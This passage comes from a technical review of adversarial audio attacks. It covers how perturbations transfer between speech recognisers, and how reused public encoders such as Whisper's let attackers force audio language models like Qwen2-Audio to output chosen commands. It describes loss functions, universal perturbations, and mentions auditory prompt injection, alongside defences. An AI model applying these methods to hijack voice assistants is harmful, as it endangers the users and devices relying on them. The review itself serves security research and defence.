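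More surprisingly, transfer was lower with MFCCs than with trainable layers. Copies that compute the same MFCCs share the feature extractor's Jacobian, which ought to make their gradients more alike. Abdullah and colleagues think that MFCCs smooth the input and so help each copy learn a more robust decision boundary. Without MFCCs, transfer fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, which they attribute to the perturbation overfitting the substitute.

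Removing the recurrent layer from the small model more than doubled transfer, but recurrence can't explain the lack of transfer between full-sized recognisers. The recogniser wav2letter has no recurrent layers, yet in the same study no adversarial examples transferred between several copies of it trained on LibriSpeech. A large vocabulary and long sentences are apparently enough to prevent transfer without recurrence.

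*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) extended the comparison to newer recognisers and to untargeted attacks. All of the models were trained on LibriSpeech, and some use LSTM layers while others use transformers. The untargeted attack is PGD at an SNR of 25 dB, and the targeted one is Carlini and Wagner's. In the last column, a low word error rate means the attack succeeded, and the rate can exceed 100% if the model outputs extra words.

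| Substitute → target | Error rate, no attack | Error rate, untargeted | Error against attacker's sentence, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → transformer | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer → LSTM | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base → Large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large → Base | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

Every substitute caused extra errors on its target, but only the last pair came anywhere near producing the attacker's sentence. Olivier and Raj attribute this partial success to self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from speech without transcripts. The two wav2vec 2.0 models differ in architecture and starting weights, so shared weights can't explain it. Shared training data can't fully explain it either, because the LSTM and transformer models also learned from the same collection. *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised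 Speech Recognition Models* also finds that models pretrained this way are unusually vulnerable to transferred attacks.

Abdullah and colleagues recommend that researchers use signal-processing attacks such as Kenansville, which do transfer. Olivier and Raj tried Kenansville on the same models and found little effect at SNRs above 20 dB, while the louder versions were easy to hear. They suspect it works best on recordings that are already hard to recognise, since the original study's examples were of lower quality than LibriSpeech.

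### Why classifiers are easier targets

Several earlier studies successfully transferred attacks between audio classifiers, including those by Kreuk and colleagues on speaker verification, Koerich and colleagues on music, and Gong and Poellabauer, who used a substitute for WaveRNN. These results are compatible with the failures in transcription because the attacks had much easier goals.

The classifiers choose among a few labels, and most of the attacks counted as successful if the classifier chose any wrong one. Speaker verification has only two answers, accept or reject, so any error on an impostor's recording means the system accepts the impostor. A general sensitivity to noise can also cause such errors, but it will practically never make a speech recogniser output a specific sentence such as "transfer money to my account".

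The perturbations were also fairly loud. Koerich and colleagues' best transferred attack had an SNR of 14.6 dB, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to find a perturbation just large enough to cause a misclassification.

A targeted attack can transfer when the output is a single label, as in speaker identification. FakeBob's examples, computed on the attackers' own model, made Azure identify the chosen speaker 26% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues propose also requiring the user to say a particular text, which a speech recogniser would check, and argue that the attack would fail at this check. But an attacker can say the required words and perturb the audio only to change which speaker is identified. The attack would then need the recogniser to transcribe the speech correctly, which is much easier to arrange than a chosen mistake.

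### Adding noise during the attack

Chen and colleagues dispute the claim that transfer between recognisers almost always fails. They argue that the 2020 examples were fitted too closely to DeepSpeech and contained only weak traces of the target phrase. They used the same gradient method but added Yakura and Sakuma's technique of simulating noise and room echoes at every step, so that the perturbation has to survive distortion.

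They tried to plant ten phrases in a two-second clip of a song, using DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the substitute. Five phrases transferred to at least one other system:

| Phrase | Worked on the substitute | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft speech service |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 75 |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 30 |
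| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 87 |

The last two phrases worked on Microsoft's service but not on the next version of DeepSpeech, so similarity between the models evidently wasn't decisive. However, each row comes from a single optimisation whose output the researchers saved every ten steps, so the table represents five attacks, not 439. They also counted a success if the phrase appeared among the target's top five or ten transcripts. This looser rule doesn't explain the disagreement with Abdullah and colleagues, who also checked the top ten and found no successes.

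Loudness probably explains much of the transfer. The SNRs were between 4 and 12 dB, so the perturbation had between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the music's amplitude. Chen and colleagues noticed that timing also seemed to matter. In four-second clips, the attack stretched "weather" to about twice its normal length. In shorter clips the timing was closer to ordinary speech, and two-second clips gave the best results. A perturbation may therefore transfer best when it resembles a faint recording of the phrase, which any good recogniser would transcribe.

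Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, measured how noise during the optimisation affected 20 examples with the target phrase "turn off the light". Without noise, one or two of the 20 worked on each of three commercial speech services, compared with eight to ten with moderate noise. The most examples, 11 or 12, worked at a noise level where the perturbation completely covered the music.

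However, the relationship was erratic, and nothing transferred at one level between these two. The researchers also queried the services throughout the optimisation and counted an example as a success if any version of it worked, so the test was a mixture of transfer and search.

### Combining several substitutes

A perturbation that fools several different models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Guo and colleagues combined the gradients of DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo in two ways. The first picks one model at random for each step. The second averages the gradients, giving less weight to larger ones so that no single model dominates. Both methods also set random parts of the input to zero before computing a gradient, which has an effect similar to adding more models.

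They planted four short commands in four-second music clips, making 20 examples with each method. The table compares these with earlier attacks that use a single substitute:

| Attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Baidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, Lingvo only | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| CommanderSong, Kaldi only | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Three models, random choice | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
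| Three models, weighted average | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The gain over a single substitute is large, but the difference between the two ensemble methods could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of using several models, because the new attacks also add noise and Guo and colleagues don't report how loud their perturbations were. In their earlier test with one target phrase, averaging gradients over quieter copies of the same recording worked on 12 to 14 of 20 examples without an ensemble.

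The resulting examples were still fragile. When Guo and colleagues reduced the sampling rate or added weak noise before submitting them, at most two of the 20 worked on any service. A service could make either change itself, although the study doesn't report how much this would harm recognition of ordinary speech.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* describes a stricter version of the ensemble approach, which combines substitute models of deliberately different types and never queries the target while making the example. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR* (2024) instead changes where the perturbation goes, using a voice-activity detector to account for which parts of the recording contain speech. It reports better results than earlier methods across five models in attacks meant to cause transcription errors.

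### Targeting what recognisers have in common

Another approach is to direct the perturbation at a part of the computation that is similar in most recognisers. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, compute the usual attack loss on DeepSpeech 2 and add a second term based on the lower layers of the speech encoder WavLM. This term steers the perturbation towards the basic properties of sound that lower layers tend to represent. Different recognisers all need these properties, while higher layers tend to be more specific to the model and its training.

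The method adds a term to existing attacks, three of which Jin and colleagues used as baselines. The targets were the Alibaba and iFlytek services and Whisper-large-v3. They report better transfer with the added term, but they count a transfer as successful when more than half of the characters in the transcript change. The success rates therefore measure disruption rather than control over the output, and Jin and colleagues leave targeted transfer to future work. The SNRs were about 8 to 15 dB, so the perturbation had roughly 18% to 40% of the speech's amplitude. Some of the disruption could be a reaction to any noise that loud.

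Liao and colleagues go further with their vocoder-based attack, which makes the whole change inside WavLM's learned features. It also damaged recognisers that played no part in the optimisation:

| Recogniser | Words wrong under attack |
|---|---|
| Whisper-small, the substitute | 75.4% |
| Whisper-large | 53.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% |
| HuBERT | 39.8% |

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 are self-supervised encoders with a CTC output, unlike Whisper, which generates its transcript one token at a time. Most of the waveform attacks in the same comparison transferred poorly to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. On average across the transfer tests, the new attack produced a word error rate 26.6 percentage points higher than the best waveform attack did.

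*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from self-supervised CTC models to Whisper-small, and found almost none. It tried four black-box methods in 12 configurations, with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT as substitutes. Whisper's word error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4% in every configuration, even though the study's own attack transferred well between CTC models. Among those models, perturbations made with wav2vec 2.0 transferred better than those made with HuBERT.

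The two studies use different attacks, and Liao and colleagues allow much larger changes to the waveform, so the results don't show that transfer from Whisper is inherently easier than transfer to it. Together, the studies suggest that small waveform perturbations still don't transfer between very different recognisers, but that deeper changes to the speech can if the attacker only wants to cause errors.

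### How far a substitute replaces the weights

How well a substitute model can replace access to the target's weights depends mostly on the attacker's goal. For causing errors, a good substitute now provides much of what the weights would. In Liao and colleagues' tests, the word error rates on unfamiliar recognisers were between 53% and 70% of the rate on the substitute. An attack computed directly on each target would be a fairer reference and would probably cause more errors.

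Attacks can produce short commands without access to the target model's weights, but the evidence comes from a few phrases hidden in music with loud perturbations, and simple processing removed most of the effect. For arbitrary sentences, attacks still depend almost entirely on access to the weights. None of these substitute methods comes close to Carlini and Wagner's white-box results across different architectures.

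Perturbations can transfer well when the target shares pretrained weights with the substitute. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that perturbations made on a public recogniser work almost as well against private versions fine-tuned from it as perturbations made with white-box access to those private versions.

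## When the speech encoder is public

Few attackers have all of a commercial speech system's weights, but many can get some of them. Developers often attach their own classifier or language model to a public speech encoder, such as wav2vec 2.0 or the encoder of the recogniser Whisper. Even if they keep the attached layers secret, an attacker can download the encoder and so has grey-box access. The encoder is the most important part to have because sound reaches the later layers only through it. In Mistral's Voxtral Small, according to *Voxtral* (2025), the encoder has only 640 million of the 24.3 billion parameters, but it provides all the language model's information about a recording.

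### Which systems reuse public encoders

Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, a language model that answers questions about recordings, is a typical case. Its encoder started from the weights of Whisper-large-v3 (Chu, Xu and colleagues, *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, 2024). Voxtral's encoder also comes from Whisper-large-v3. *Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an open model from the company StepFun that reuses Qwen2-Audio's encoder, and *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a StepFun reasoning model that reuses a Qwen2 audio encoder.

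*Whisper-AuT* (2026) notes that language models with audio input typically rely on Whisper. *MISHAP-Bench* (September 2026), a test of such models, still includes several that use Whisper's or Qwen2-Audio's encoder. Video generators use these encoders too. *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing wav2vec 2.0 with Whisper-large for matching lip movements to speech.

Encoders with the same origin may have different weights. Chu and colleagues list the parameters of Qwen2-Audio's encoder among those they trained, so the encoder probably differs from the original Whisper release. Voxtral's developers froze its encoder during the first pass over the training data, which implies that they trained it later. StepFun kept Step-Audio-R1's encoder frozen throughout training, so its weights should match the public ones exactly.

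Some developers have moved away from borrowed encoders. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained from scratch on 20 million hours of audio. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) also describes a custom-trained encoder, because Whisper's uses later audio that isn't available during live transcription. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) is a more recent example of the move away from borrowed encoders. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 has no audio encoder, according to *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026). But a developer's own encoder can still be public. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) counts Qwen3-Omni among open-source models, so attackers can also get Qwen3-Omni's encoder.

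### Causing errors in fine-tuned recognisers

In their 2022 comparison of recognisers, Olivier and Raj included an attack that uses only a public encoder. They took the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base encoder, c, and looked for a small perturbation that would

maximise ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖²

This pushes the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value, without a transcript or any later layers. They then tested the altered recordings on complete recognisers:

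| Recogniser | Words wrong, no attack | 30 dB SNR | 20 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the attacked encoder, 960 hours | 3.5% | 48.8% | 96.4% |
| Fine-tuned from the attacked encoder, 100 hours | 6.3% | 28.6% | 82.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

Fine-tuning had changed the weights in the first two recognisers, but not enough to stop the attack. The one with more fine-tuning was the more vulnerable. The attack had little effect on wav2vec 2.0 Large, which has a similar design but separately trained weights.

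*TransferBreaker* found the same weakness in larger models. Its researchers fine-tuned four public recognisers, including two versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed untargeted perturbations on the original public models, using the whole recogniser rather than just the encoder, at an SNR of at least 27 dB. These perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. The originals averaged about 136%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Fine-tuning therefore weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still useless. Increasing the Polish fine-tuning data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%.

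### Making other recognisers output a chosen sentence

Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence is much harder, and attacks built on one recogniser had almost always failed to do this on another trained separately. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, tested such attacks on models with self-supervised pretraining. They chose 85 LibriSpeech recordings and gave each one a target sentence of similar length from another recording. They then altered each recording to lower the combined loss of two public recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and kept the version that worked best on a third, Data2Vec Base. The average SNR was 30 dB.

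They measured targeted success as

max(1 − word error rate against the target, 0)

so 80% means roughly that four words in five were right, not that four sentences in five were.

| Recogniser | Speech used for pretraining | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, a substitute | Libri-Light | 88% |
| HuBERT Large, a substitute | Libri-Light | 87% |
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 81% |
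| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | LibriSpeech | 56% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 22% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, another version | Common Voice | 20% |
| Four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining | None | 6% to 8% |

None of the recognisers from HuBERT XLarge downwards shares weights with the substitutes, so a similar pretraining method was enough for partial control. Similar data also helped. The models above 50% were all pretrained on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light, two collections of read English.

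When Olivier and colleagues raised the perturbation to 22 dB, success on HuBERT XLarge reached 95.5%, but success on the four recognisers without pretraining fell to between 1% and 4%. The 6% to 8% shown for those four in the table probably comes from chance matches between common words.

Most of the pretrained recognisers also used a language model to correct their output towards plausible English. This helped the attacker because the target sentences were plausible English. Without the language model, the success rate on HuBERT XLarge was 64%.

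A simpler attack works when the substitute and the target share encoder weights. In further tests, Olivier and colleagues used one substitute at a time and a tenth as many steps. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech, had a targeted success rate of 54% on a recogniser fine-tuned from the same encoder with 100 hours, and 34% on one fine-tuned with a single hour. The rate was 11% on a version of wav2vec 2.0 Large, and zero on the eight other recognisers with different encoders. But the attack did not need shared weights with every substitute. Perturbations computed on HuBERT Large alone reached 55% on HuBERT XLarge and 39% on wav2vec 2.0 Large.

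### Why shared pretraining might help

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 recognisers without it. Perturbations hardly transferred between these and pretrained models in either direction. The two recognisers were also much less accurate than usual, with word error rates of 9% and 11%, which could have distorted the comparison. They therefore included pretrained models trained on so little labelled speech that their error rates were 11% and 24.5%. These were still vulnerable, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result.

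Their explanation is that a targeted attack transfers only if the two models have learned many of the same features. Speech contains a lot of redundant information, so a recogniser trained only to transcribe can succeed using only some of the available cues, and two such recognisers may rely on different ones. Self-supervised pretraining hides parts of the speech and trains the model to predict them from the rest. This requires a much fuller description of the sound, so two models pretrained this way are likely to share more features.

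Two smaller experiments support the first part of this account. On images, an attack that targeted only the most likely label transferred more than 30% of the time. As the attack targeted more of the ranking, the transfer rate fell to about 10%, which is chance, although the attack still worked on the substitute more than 95% of the time. On five small speech recognisers without self-supervised pretraining, an attack that only added the word "But" to the start of the transcript transferred 18% of the time.

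These results show that more demanding targets transfer less. They don't show that pretraining makes features overlap, which Olivier and colleagues did not measure.

### Imitating another recording inside the encoder

An attacker who knows the encoder exactly can aim for a chosen output without any gradient from the later layers. They run a recording of the desired phrase, such as synthetic speech, through the encoder, then perturb a different recording until its encoder output is nearly the same. Since the later layers then receive nearly the same vectors, they should respond as they would to the desired phrase. The gradient starts at the encoder's output and runs back through the encoder and the log-mel spectrogram to the waveform.

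Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, measure the mismatch with

loss = (1/T) · Σₜ (1 − Aₜ·Bₜ / (‖Aₜ‖ · ‖Bₜ‖))

where Aₜ is the encoder's output vector for frame t of the perturbed recording, Bₜ is the corresponding vector for the desired phrase, and T is the number of frames. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A frame adds nothing to the sum if its vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

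Computing the cosine separately for each frame prevents a few long vectors from dominating the result. Suppose there are two frames. In the first, both vectors have length 10 and match exactly, while in the second, both have length 1 and are at right angles. A single cosine over all the numbers would give a loss of only 0.01 even though half of the frames are wrong, whereas averaging the per-frame losses gives 0.5.

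The attack is also universal, meaning that one perturbation has to work on any recording. Ziv and colleagues minimise the average loss over many LibriSpeech recordings, with no sample of the perturbation exceeding 0.02, or 2% of full scale. They made one perturbation for each of three phrases and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections:

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" | Random noise, same limit |
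|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style speech | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| LibriSpeech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| One-second commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |

An attack counted as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing. For "Hey Qwen", alternative spellings such as "Quinn" also counted. The comparison with noise rules out a general reaction to interference as the explanation. But the test measured only control of the transcript, not whether an assistant connected to a lock would open it.

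The other comparison, with an attack that computes gradients through the entire model, covers only memory use and running time. For 1,000 steps, the encoder-only attack needed 7.8 GB of memory instead of 15.5 GB and took about two minutes instead of seven and a half. Ziv and colleagues give no success rate for the full attack, so we can't tell from their results how much an attacker's success rate drops from not knowing the language model.

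They also describe the perturbation as imperceptible, but based on a spectrogram rather than a listening test. If the perturbation reached its limit at every sample, the SNR would be about 14 dB for speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1. Listeners in earlier studies easily heard noise at that level. A perturbation that mostly stays well below the limit would be quieter.

### Whether the result applies to closed products

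Ziv and colleagues argue that many closed products reuse the same open encoders and are therefore exposed to this attack, but their experiment doesn't test that claim. They attacked Qwen2-Audio, which they describe as "equipped with" the Whisper-large-v3 encoder, and apparently used the same encoder weights to compute and test the perturbations. They did not attack a closed product, or try a perturbation made on the original Whisper release against a model whose developers had since trained the encoder further.

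The experiment shows that an attacker with the target's exact encoder doesn't need the rest of the model. This result should carry over best to systems that keep a public encoder frozen, such as Step-Audio-R1, although a different language model might react differently to the remaining mismatch. For systems with a fine-tuned encoder, the closest evidence is the 34% and 54% that Olivier and colleagues reported for recognisers that share a pretrained encoder. Those attacks computed gradients through a complete recogniser and made a new perturbation for every recording, so a universal attack on the encoder alone might do worse.

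Some audio language models also convert the encoder's output into discrete tokens, which interrupt the gradient as a neural codec's codebooks do. Attackers who have the weights can still estimate a useful gradient by replacing the hard choice of a token with differentiable sampling, as Chen, Wang and colleagues did in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026).

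### What fine-tuning or secrecy would change

Fine-tuning a borrowed encoder makes a system more accurate, so developers already have a reason to do it. When *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* adapted one large recogniser to new languages, freezing the encoder raised the error rate by 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. But ordinary fine-tuning optimises accuracy on normal speech and does not target the weaknesses a model inherits from the encoder. *TransferBreaker*'s 1,000-hour experiment suggests that these weaknesses mostly remain.

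Fine-tuning on attacked speech works much better. In *TransferBreaker*, training on perturbations computed using the model being trained reduced the average error rate under attack from 92.6% to 42.8%. The paper's own method, which also uses perturbations computed using the original public encoder, reduced it to 27.8%. However, this method had an error rate of 18.9% on ordinary speech, compared with 16.4% after normal fine-tuning.

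This defence is weaker against an attacker who knows about it, because they can download the same original and train a defended copy. Perturbations made on such copies raised the error rate to 43.1% on average across the Polish and Portuguese models. The researchers also gave the attacker the same training data, so that only the random seed differed, and compared this with full access to the target:

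| Attacker's knowledge | Whisper, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public original only | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| Defence, different data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% |
| Defence, same data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% |
| The target's weights | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% |

Hiding the fine-tuned weights from an attacker who knew everything else lowered the error rate by only eight or nine percentage points. All of these attacks were untargeted, and the gap could be wider when the attacker tries to make the model output a chosen sentence.

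Another option is to make the public encoder more robust, so that every system built on it benefits. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) tries this with wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. It tests whether the robustness carries over to classifiers for keywords, intentions, speakers and emotions, including under attacks adapted to the defence.

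If the encoder were private and trained from scratch, an attacker would not have its exact gradients and would have to use a substitute encoder. This should make it much harder to force the system to output a chosen sentence, but it would protect less against attacks that only cause transcription errors. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, perturbations made using wav2vec 2.0 raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to 11% on average, although the two encoders were trained separately.

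How a private encoder is trained may matter too. The encoder of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR begins with self-supervised pretraining, which made targeted attacks transfer in Olivier and colleagues' experiments. If their explanation is right, secrecy would protect such an encoder less than one trained only on transcribed speech. Training an encoder from scratch is also expensive, and the protection lasts only while the developer keeps the weights private.
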